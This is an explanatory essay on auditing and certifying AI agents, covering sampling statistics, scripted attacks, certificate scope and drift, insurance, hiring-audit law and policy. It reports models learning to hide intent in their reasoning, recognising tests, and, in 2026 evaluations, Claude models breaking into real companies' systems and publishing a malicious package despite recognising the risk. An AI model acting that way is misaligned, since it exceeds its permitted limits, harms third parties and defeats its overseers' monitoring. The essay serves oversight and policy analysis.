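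Auditors should pay most attention to what the agent can access, because a database that returns only the current customer's record protects other customers even if a stranger persuades the agent to ignore its instructions. In SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing*, Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck says that authorisation has to be built into the infrastructure and not left to "the model's read of its situation". According to Aguardic, the evidence AIUC-1 asks for includes settings, screenshots of code and logs. A screenshot shows only how one setting looked on the day the vendor took it, so auditors should test the live system.

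### What only the developer knows

After all this, neither the auditor nor the retailer knows what data the developer trained the model on, how the model did in tests before release, or how often other companies' agents have leaked addresses while running on it.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an auditor might read it for signs that the agent knowingly broke a rule. But OpenAI found that penalising "bad thoughts" in a model's reasoning did not stop most of the misbehaviour and taught the model to hide its intent, according to a research notice on OpenAI's *Trust Portal*. A log with no such signs is therefore weaker evidence if the developer trained the model that way, and usually only the developer can say whether it did.

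A contract could fill some of these gaps. The developer might promise to keep a named version of the model available for six months, give 30 days' notice before replacing it, report any newly found weakness within 72 hours, and state which safety filters run on the retailer's traffic. The developer could also share its own auditors' reports with the retailer's auditor. A retailer that spends $3,000 a month will usually have to accept the developer's standard terms, though a software vendor with thousands of clients might get some of these promises.

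Developers also publish evidence. AIUC-1 calls for the developer's documents on testing for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Aguardic calls collecting them straightforward, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish safety evaluations. But those documents contain little about refunds or addresses, and they mostly describe the model without the retailer's instructions and database.

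That omission matters because a system built from safe parts can still be unsafe, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) explains. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still cause harm once a company connects it to a chain of tools, and strong controls can keep the risk from a worrying model low. By this argument, the retailer would still need somebody to test the assembled agent, even with excellent evidence from the developer. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, now runs AVERI, a non-profit that campaigns for independent audits of leading AI companies.

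### What 5,000 clean tests prove

Suppose the auditor draws 5,000 of the agent's real conversations at random and finds no leaked address in any of them. A rare failure can easily miss a sample of that size. If the agent leaks an address in a share *p* of its conversations, the chance that all 5,000 are clean is

(1 − *p*)^5000

When the leak rate *p* is 0.06%, the chance that every test is clean is about 5%, and at any higher rate it is smaller. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the agent leaks in no more than 0.06% of conversations, or 600 in a million. For *n* clean tests, the limit is about 3/*n*, because (1 − *p*)^*n* is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small, and e^(−3) is about 5%.

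| Clean conversations in the sample | Highest leak rate consistent with the result | Leaks per million | Leaks a month at the retailer (50,000 conversations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 500 |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 600 | 30 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 | 0.5 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be zero. But if the standard allows one leak in 100,000 conversations, as in the earlier example of a regulatory market, the auditor needs 300,000 conversations without a leak to confirm that the system meets it, which is every conversation the retailer has in six months.

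The rule also assumes that the 5,000 conversations are independent and that somebody would recognise a leak. If an automated checker catches only half of the leaks, the ceiling doubles to 0.12%. If the 5,000 tests are really 50 different requests sent 100 times each, and the agent handles a given request the same way every time, the auditor has only 50 independent results and the ceiling rises to 6%. A low overall ceiling also doesn't rule out a much higher failure rate for a small group of customers. If 2% of customers write in broken English, the sample contains about 100 of their conversations, and the agent could be failing 3% of those customers without any failure appearing in the sample.

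Retesting can also make a clean result weaker evidence. An agent that leaks in exactly 0.06% of conversations has a 5% chance of producing a sample with no leaks, but over ten attempts its chance of producing at least one such sample is 40%. A vendor that reports only its last test can therefore pass by luck, so the auditor should publish the number of earlier attempts. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC helps applicants fix gaps before it runs its technical tests. This is sensible if it makes the agent safer, but passing is much weaker evidence if the vendor has already seen the test messages.

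### Why scripted attacks measure something else

Certifiers of AI agents rely heavily on scripted attacks, which are messages written in advance to make an agent misbehave. If an agent withstands 5,000 of them, the 3/*n* rule puts a ceiling of about 0.06%, with 95% confidence, on its failure rate for other messages drawn at random from the same collection. That ceiling doesn't apply to real use, because the messages weren't sampled from it.

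The agent might resist every attack and still reveal an address in an ordinary conversation, perhaps because two customers have the same name. Real attackers also revise messages that fail and reuse ones that work, rather than picking messages at random. If one automated attempt in 2,000 gets through, an attacker who makes 2,000 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. If the successful message then works half the time, the attacker can send it 1,000 times and collect about 500 addresses.

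Scripted attacks can also make an agent look worse than it is in practice. If an agent fails on one scripted attack in ten, but only one conversation in 10,000 is hostile and real attackers do no better than the script, it would fail about ten times in a million conversations. The agent that got through 5,000 conversations without a failure could still be failing 600 times in a million.

Scripted attacks are good at finding faults. If a particular trick turns up once in a million conversations, an auditor would need to sample about three million to be 95% sure of seeing it, whereas a script can include it on the first day. Auditors need both sampling and scripted attacks, and should report the results separately. The more than 5,000 simulations behind ElevenLabs' certificate may have found many faults, but they can't be used to calculate a failure rate for ElevenLabs' customers.

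### How far test results carry over

Evaluators are cautious about what their tests can show. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make sure we can learn much from a test about other settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that researchers haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems well, and that each step from a model to a system to several interacting agents adds sources of variation. Conrad Stosz of the non-profit Transluce still counts evaluations among the best available evidence about safety. Mallen agrees that they can be informative, and thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal.

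Models that recognise tests are a newer difficulty. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in an open statement that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" where they believe nobody is watching. His claim is that a test can no longer recreate the conditions people worry about most. In March 2026, Anthropic's researchers reported on the company's *Alignment Science Blog* that they had worked on measuring how easily audit transcripts can be distinguished from real interactions, and on whether an automated auditor becomes more convincing when given real deployment resources.

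Anthropic has also described the limits of its own tests. In a study of automated safety research, it noted that some failures are too rare or too recent for any benchmark to exist. After several of its models broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, Anthropic wrote that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for the same behaviour, including a hacking exercise that the model cannot solve within the rules. These tests should catch a repeat, but they are less useful for finding new kinds of failure.

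The retailer's auditor is in a better position than someone looking for a dangerous tendency in a general-purpose model. The agent does a limited job and has thousands of real conversations a month, and she can place test customers with ordinary names and genuine orders among the real customers. The test customers should not all have the same address, because even a weak model might notice that.

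### How a certificate ages

The auditor's findings describe the agent she tested, but the retailer and the developer can both change it the next day. Brundage and colleagues call the resulting error *configuration drift*. They note that changing settings such as instructions, filters, tools, memory and sources of information can alter an AI system's behaviour even when the model stays the same, and warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. At the retailer, a staff member might replace the returns policy document or connect the agent to customers' loyalty accounts.

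A certificate can also go out of date even if neither the retailer nor the developer changes anything. An agent that resisted every known attack in March may fail if someone publishes a new way to trick language models in April.

Management-system certificates can remain valid when a company changes the models in its product, because they cover the procedure for making such changes. Microsoft's Copilot assistant received its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in March 2025 and passed its next audit with no findings, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test*. Between the two audits, Microsoft made GPT-5 the default model, added Anthropic's Claude models as an option and brought another product, Copilot Studio, under the certificate. Microsoft reviews outside model providers for security and privacy before it uses them, and an auditor can check that it did. But a business that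 switches from GPT-5 to Claude can't learn from the certificate whether the answers will get better or worse.

Each SOC 2 report covers a fixed period. OpenAI's latest covers July 2025 to June 2026, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so a buyer who reads the report this winter will learn about the controls in place before the attack. Even if the report covered July, it would probably contain little about the attack, because it covers the products that OpenAI sells to businesses.

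### What the applicant leaves out

A certificate can apply to an AI system, a component, a development process, a developer, an operator or a whole organisation, according to *RAI Certification*, a guide from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The applicant usually decides which. Schellman, an audit firm that issues ISO certificates, says that organisations generally set the scope to cover the systems their customers use, since customers usually ask for the certificate. IBM obtained its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its Granite language models.

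Scope can also vary within one company. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) shows which of its enterprise products are in scope for three audit programmes (SOC 2 and two ISO standards for security and privacy). ChatGPT Enterprise is in scope for all three, but OpenAI Presence, a platform for running voice and chat agents that deal with customers, is in scope for two. The retailer could easily miss this if it only asked whether OpenAI was certified.

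Brundage and colleagues call a related mistake *portfolio blindness*. An auditor finds a company's best-known system well controlled but doesn't examine a riskier one, such as an internal tool with wider permissions than the public product. At the retailer, that could be a second agent that helps warehouse staff and can open every customer's record because nobody expected strangers to reach it.

### Annual, quarterly and event-triggered checks

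Suppose the retailer's agent changes eight times a year and a full retest costs $10,000. Suppose also that one change, which is equally likely to come at any time, makes the agent leak two addresses a day until somebody tests it.

| When the auditor retests | Average delay before she finds the fault | Addresses leaked | Yearly cost | What she may miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year | 6 months | About 365 | $10,000 | Most changes, for months |
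| Every quarter | 6 to 7 weeks | About 91 | $40,000 | A fault that appears and disappears between tests |
| Three days after each change | 3 days | 6 | $80,000 | Changes nobody reports, and new attacks |

Event-triggered checks look best in this example, but they depend on somebody noticing and reporting the event. A developer may update a model without telling the retailer, and a new attack isn't a change at the retailer. A vendor could also call a change minor to avoid paying for a test. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that experts don't yet agree on how large a change should trigger recertification. Quarterly tests don't require anyone to judge this.

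One proposal is to match each check to how quickly its subject changes. Auditors would review slow-moving things like governance once or twice a year, examine releases and incidents as they happen, and use automated monitoring for the system's behaviour and settings. For the retailer, this monitoring could be cheap. A program could ask the agent the same 200 questions every night and alert the auditor when the answers shift, so she would run the full test only when there was a reason to.

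They would also have each certificate list its conditions, such as the model version and safety settings, and lapse or drop to a lower grade when one no longer holds. Similarly, an aviation organisation has to seek an amendment to its approval when a change means it no longer meets the requirements. AIUC-1 only partly does this. AIUC retests each agent every quarter, but the certificate reflects only the annual audit, according to Zeltser, so a buyer can't tell from it how the agent did in later quarterly tests.

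### AVERI's four levels

Audits also differ in how much the auditor takes on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this explicit. They designed the levels for developers of the most advanced models, and stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor can use | What could still escape her |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of the model, with safety filters on and off, plus the company's own statements | Practice that differs from the documents, and anything the company hides |
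| AAL-2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Internal documents, training logs, staff interviews, and checks that the audited model is the deployed one | Problems in systems she did not sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | Every model's inner workings, and authority to examine any process | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring itself |
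| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Hardware checks, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI in general, and want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 the highest level reached in current practice, and counted METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among its first examples. They did not think AAL-3 or AAL-4 was feasible yet. AAL-4 borrows from the verification of arms treaties and could one day support an agreement between the United States and China.

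Even AAL-1 requires more than evaluators usually get. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outsiders often have only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. METR's more recent access at Anthropic, which included laptops and internal tools, seems closer to AAL-2.

AIUC has an interest in the proposal. It is one of AVERI's funders, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, and its co-founder Rajiv Dattani is one of the paper's more than 40 authors. Employees of leading AI companies have also donated to AVERI. The levels don't obviously favour AIUC, and at AAL-3 companies would not be allowed to pay their auditors, which would rule out AIUC's current business model.

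The retailer could not afford an audit at any of these levels, but it would not have to pay for one alone. If a developer with 10,000 business customers paid $1 million for an AAL-2 audit, the cost would be $100 per customer. The retailer's own auditor could use the same distinction on a smaller scale. She can accept the retailer's list of who has access to customer data, check a sample of it, or take the list from the live system herself without warning. Buyers would learn a good deal from a certificate that stated which of these she did.

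### Certified developers and the incidents of 2026

Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all hold ISO/IEC 42001 certification, according to CEPA, a think tank, though some only for part of their AI work. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* describes the company's AI management system as covering its consumer and business products and models. Two of these companies had serious incidents in 2026.

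Anthropic received its certificate from Schellman in January 2025 and presented it as independent validation of a framework that included "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended" (Anthropic, 2025). In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, Claude models had got into the systems of a total of three real organisations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, a company that helped run the tests, had left the connection open.

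In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target and reached several hundred rows of its data. The model's reasoning showed that it carried on after recognising that the systems were real. Another model, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that other people's computers downloaded 15 times. A follow-up letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, quotes the company's finding that Mythos 5 had correctly recognised that this would be a real attack if its environment was real, and then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". Models can evidently mistake real environments for tests, as well as tests for real environments.

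The earliest incident dated from April, so it went unnoticed for about three months. Casar's letter argues that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic acted quickly once it looked, suspending all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first signs, and notifying the organisations four days later, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026). Two of the three organisations had not known about the incidents. An outside auditor might well have missed them too, because a random sample of 5,000 of the 141,006 runs would have had about an 81% chance of including none of the six involved.

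Another failure would have been much easier to find. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that block a model from helping anyone make a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these did not run on conversations with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026). The gap began four months after Schellman issued the certificate.

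None of this shows that Schellman did its job badly or that certification made Anthropic less safe. The break-ins are weak evidence of how the retailer's agent would behave, because they happened in test environments where Anthropic had deliberately switched off its cyber safeguards (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). OpenAI's case is harder to interpret because its security page doesn't give the date it obtained its certificate. It is also hard to compare certified developers with uncertified ones, because so many of the leading companies hold the certificate and a developer that never reviews its logs has nothing to disclose.

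The incidents do show that a company can hold the certificate and still fail seriously at monitoring and at supervising a supplier, both of which an AI management system is supposed to cover. The filter gap is the more troubling failure. ISO certificates require a lighter audit every year, and Anthropic's would normally have fallen due around January 2026, while the filters were off. The auditor may have had no reason to check them, since a scope limited to customers' systems would have excluded the contractors' conversations.

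An auditor does not need thousands of tests to find a filter that is missing from a whole channel, provided that channel's conversations are in scope. The gap should show up in the first conversation she checks there, whereas ruling out a leak that happens once in 100,000 conversations, with 95% confidence, takes about 300,000 clean ones. A retailer's customers, for example, might reach its AI agent through the website, the phone line and a messaging app. The auditor could take ten conversations from each and ask for the filter's record of every one, which would take a morning.

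## Who would insist on a certificate, and for which harms

The retailer will pay for checks like these only if somebody it depends on insists on them. Business customers, insurers, courts, consumers and governments all put pressure on companies that deploy AI. But few ask for a certificate, and they care most about their own losses.

### Business and government buyers

Business buyers have the most direct power because they can refuse to sign a contract. Brundage expects large companies that run critical processes on AI to demand audits before they buy, according to The Decoder. That is a forecast, and the published evidence about buyers is mostly surveys. In BSI's own research, only 28% of business leaders knew what data their AI models used, according to Biometric Update. Managers who don't know this about their own systems are unlikely to question suppliers closely, though they might welcome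 a certificate that saves them from having to.

One large customer can be enough to get an AI agent certified. Suppose a bank that pays the software vendor $2 million a year insists on AIUC-1. The vendor gets its agent certified, and a retailer that pays $3,000 a month can then buy the same agent without having asked for certification. But the vendor will set the audit's scope to satisfy the bank, so the audit may leave out the refund tool that only retailers use.

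Governments already set IT security conditions for some of their suppliers. Britain asks for Cyber Essentials in some contracts, and American federal agencies require security assessments of cloud services under FedRAMP. Neither scheme tests whether an AI agent behaves well. There is little public evidence that governments generally require an AI safety certificate from suppliers, though they could do so without passing a law. A health ministry also has more reason than a shoe retailer to worry about harm to people outside the contract.

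### Insurers are mostly backing away

Brundage also thinks insurers could require independent evaluations before covering companies that rely heavily on AI. "Insurance moves fast," he said, and insurers have acted quickly on AI, but mostly to stop covering it.

In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers and is unrelated to the ISO that publishes standards, issued six forms that exclude harm from generative AI. Rosanes's *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* reports 4,078 state-level records of insurers filing such exclusions by the end of July 2026, 2,369 of them already in force. The count comes from Trades Coverage, which sells insurance. A filing only lets an insurer use a form, so the count doesn't show how many policies contain an exclusion.

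Under the main form, a company's general liability policy no longer covers bodily injury, property damage, or "personal and advertising injury" (which includes libel and some breaches of privacy), according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Suppose the retailer's agent tells a customer that a camping stove is safe to use inside a tent, and the fumes poison him. The retailer's policy might once have paid his claim, but with the exclusion the retailer would probably have to pay it.

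Renting the agent from a vendor would not avoid the exclusions. Big I, an association of American insurance agents, reports in *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* that the forms define generative AI as any machine-learning model trained on data that can create content or responses. Presenters quoted in Big I's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* noted that the definitions do not separate a company's own AI tools from those it buys.

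These exclusions apply equally to a well-tested agent and a poorly tested one, so they give the retailer no reason to get a certificate. An insurer rewards care only if it offers cover and bases the price on test results, as AIUC's partners do. The law firm Fenwick says that insurers are replacing ambiguous wording with explicit cover or, more commonly, with exclusions. Mainstream insurers do not yet seem to require an AI certificate as a condition of cover. A retailer might never read the form and so miss the gap in its policy. If it does notice the gap, it might look for specialist insurance and accept the audit that comes with it.

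### Courts

Courts decide who pays for harm, though they don't ask for certificates. In American employment law, an employer that screens applicants with a vendor's software stays liable, according to National Law Review's *AI Employment Law*. The vendor may be liable too. In Mobley v. Workday, a man who made more than 150 applications through Workday's website claims that its AI discriminates against older people. In July 2024 the judge let him sue Workday as an agent of the employers, and in May 2025 she conditionally allowed others to join an age discrimination claim. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

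The threat of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to test their tools, but also a reason to hide the results, because plaintiffs can use an unfavorable audit as evidence. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) advises employers to consider having outside lawyers review their bias audits under legal privilege, which generally keeps the lawyers' advice out of court. Liability may therefore lead to more private testing but not more public certificates.

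Legislators can make testing more valuable to companies. California's SB 813 makes some AI audits relevant evidence in court. Connecticut's new law lets courts consider a company's anti-bias testing in a discrimination case, but using an automated tool is not a defence, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

### New York's audit law

Individual consumers and job applicants have less power than any of these. New York City tried to give applicants more with Local Law 144, which it began enforcing in July 2023. Employers that use automated tools to screen applicants, or staff seeking promotion, must have the tools independently audited every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The law puts the duty on the deployer, even though most employers rent the software. Its supporters hoped applicants would avoid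 biased tools and employers would then switch to fairer ones.

Auditors calculate an *impact ratio*, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If the retailer's screening tool passes 30% of men and 21% of women, the impact ratio is 0.7. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so the retailer could publish the 0.7 and keep using the tool.

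In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues tested the law a few months after it took effect. They had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as job seekers might, for up to 30 minutes each. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell a violation from an exemption. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers'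 follow-up emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, and one said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, break that rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then refused to publish it. The maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 over a year. A published ratio of 0.7 could help applicants win a discrimination case that costs far more, so a lawyer might reasonably advise the retailer to risk the fine.

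The risk of a fine was also small. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective, according to DLA Piper. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also called the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75% of their test calls never reached the department.

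That makes the small number of complaints hard to interpret. In June 2025 the department's commissioner told the city council that the department had received few (Mayuga 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She added that it was not expert in AI or discrimination, and that the administration that passed the law had given it no new resources to make up for this.

New York has therefore tested a mandate with almost no enforcement, which is weak evidence about mandates in general. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, it now has a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, and the mayor plans to add 71 posts to its staff of 450, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026). If employers publish many more audits next year, weak enforcement was probably a large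 part of the problem.

Better enforcement would not widen what the audits measure. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 public audits they could find up to November 2024, and noted that some of the auditors did not regard them as full evaluations of hiring tools. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), a study of Barcelona's public job agency, shows what a narrow audit can miss. Women made up 51.5% of the people who registered with the agency and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But when the researchers followed candidates through each stage, they found that the impact ratio between men and women for shortlisting was 0.786 for jobs with mid-range salaries and 0.758 for full-time jobs. Salary gaps persisted in 15 of 20 sectors.

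Other American legislatures have mostly chosen lighter duties for deployers. Illinois and Connecticut emphasise telling applicants about the tool and do not require bias audits. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would have required deployers to assess their systems' risks, but Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a narrower one, according to National Law Review's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026). A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would stop states for three years from specifically regulating how companies develop models, according to Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026), but that wording seems to leave room for laws on deployers.

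New York's department has also proposed a rule that would apply to the retailer's customer-service agent. Companies would have to tell customers when they are talking to a chatbot, offer a way to reach a person, and keep a log of every conversation for three years. Another proposal would stop companies from escaping liability under the city's consumer laws by blaming their technology. Neither proposal depends on an annual auditor. An inspector or any customer could check the first two duties by opening the chat window, which makes them easier to enforce than the audit law.

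### The European Union's split

The EU's AI Act requires certain checks before a company can sell a high-risk system, such as AI for hiring, education or credit scoring. In most of these fields, the provider (usually the developer) assesses its own system. Outside assessment applies mainly to biometric AI, such as systems that identify people at a distance or claim to recognise their emotions. Even there, a provider may assess itself if it fully applies the EU's harmonised standards.

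An outside body, where one is used, reviews the technical documents, the provider's quality management and, where relevant, the model's capabilities and datasets. As of October, neither the testing company DEKRA nor BSI had announced the official designation it needs for this work.

Deployers have separate duties. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, and keep its logs for at least six months. Public bodies and some private companies must also assess the system's effects on people's fundamental rights. The Act does not require deployers to hold a certificate for any of these duties.

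If the retailer uses AI to screen job applicants, the vendor itself will normally vouch for the system, and the retailer will have to supervise it. The customer-service agent is not on the high-risk list, though customers must be able to tell that they are talking to a machine. The EU has postponed the start of the high-risk rules for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

### The White House accord

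The US government has asked AI companies to accept outside auditors but has not required them to. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, companies that develop and deploy the most advanced models are to monitor those models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and have an outside auditor or evaluator assess it. An independent board committee is to oversee the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems.

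The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. It also does not specify who may audit, what counts as independence, how to test, or whether anyone must publish the results, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. Independence may be hard to define in such a small field. Robin Bloomfield, who helped found the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers.

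Some auditors want rules too. Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, the firm that issued Anthropic's ISO certificate, called the accord's loophole "giant" in *Schellman CEO* (2026) and asked who audits the AI auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from the audit firm A-LIGN, argues that a credible market also protects careful auditors from being undercut. Both firms sell assessments and could gain from rules that shut out cheaper rivals, but the danger they describe is real.

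The retailer is not a party to the accord. It might benefit if its model's developer published an auditor's findings, but the developer has not promised to do so. The accord says it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that a federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities by early February 2027.

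### Losses that fall on other people

Buyers and insurers pay to prevent losses that they would otherwise bear. In the retailer's case, that covers some harms much better than others.

| What goes wrong | Who bears the loss | Who has a reason to insist on a check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays a fraudster five refunds of $190 | The retailer | The retailer |
| It gives a customer's address to a stranger | The customer, and the retailer if she sues | The retailer, and any insurer that still covers the claim |
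| It refuses refunds to people who write in broken English | Those customers, who may never know | A regulator or campaign group |
| It writes malicious code that shuts down a hospital | The hospital and its patients | A government |

Suppose the retailer can buy two safeguards, each costing $30,000 a year. The first limits the agent's access to customer records and saves the retailer an expected $50,000 a year in claims. The second stops people from using the agent to write malicious code. Without it, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that costs a hospital and its patients $100 million, an expected loss of $100,000 a year.

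The second safeguard prevents twice as much harm, but the retailer has little reason to buy it. If investigators have a one in 20 chance of tracing the code to the retailer's agent, and the retailer has $10 million to lose, its expected loss from the attack is $500 a year.

Stricter liability alone would not make the safeguard worth buying for the retailer. Even if investigators always traced the code and courts always made the retailer pay, its expected loss would be only $10,000 a year, a third of the safeguard's cost, because it can't lose more than the $10 million it has.

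Compulsory insurance could close the gap. If the law required the retailer to carry $100 million of cover, an insurer would want at least $100,000 a year to cover an agent without the second safeguard, and the retailer would save money by installing it. The insurer would then have a reason to ask for a certificate that covers malicious code. But the insurer would have to estimate a one-in-1,000 risk from few or no past cases, and insurers are excluding AI harms that are much easier to price.

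### Catastrophic misuse

Supporters of private certification can reply that a company can't buy protection only for itself. A stranger who gets a retailer's agent to ignore its instructions can ask it for customers' addresses or for malicious code, so a retailer that pays to protect the addresses also makes the code harder to get. AIUC-1 also requires guardrails against catastrophic misuse. If corporate buyers insist on the whole certificate for their own reasons, outsiders get some protection without paying for it.

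This reply works well for ordinary misuse but less well for a catastrophe, such as somebody using AI to help make a biological weapon, because that person can choose which agent to attack. Suppose 1,000 companies run agents on the same model, and an attempt to misuse an agent succeeds 20% of the time if it is uncertified and 2% if it is certified. Certifying half the companies lowers the average success rate from 20% to 11%. If customers and strangers found these weaknesses at random, harm would fall by almost half.

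An attacker who tries ten agents at random would have an 89% chance of at least one success if none were certified, and 69% if half were. But he could use a public register of certificates to avoid certified companies, and his chance would then still be 89%. If all 1,000 agents were certified, his chance would fall to 18% over ten attempts but would be 87% over 100. These figures assume that his attempts are independent and that nobody stops him after the first few, though monitoring might.

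A safeguard at the developer works better here because it covers every company that rents the model. The developer can also notice one person trying the same request on 50 retailers' agents, which no single retailer can see. The retailer has no commercial reason to demand such a safeguard, and a vendor that wants fewer refused requests might prefer a weaker filter. The accord contains only a non-binding request that developers control such risks. The EU's AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but does not require it, according to NPR. Kokotajlo told NPR that only legal mandates, including rules on how extensive the evaluations must be, would change the balance of power between evaluators and developers.

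Private schemes could still make such a mandate easier to write. Mayuga testified that the bias audit was an undefined concept when New York's law put her department in charge of enforcing it. A legislature that wanted to require tests against misuse could start from those AIUC already runs on agents and those METR and SecureBio run on models. It would also have to pay for inspectors who can tell a good audit from a bad one, since New York's department found one problem where the Comptroller's staff found 17.
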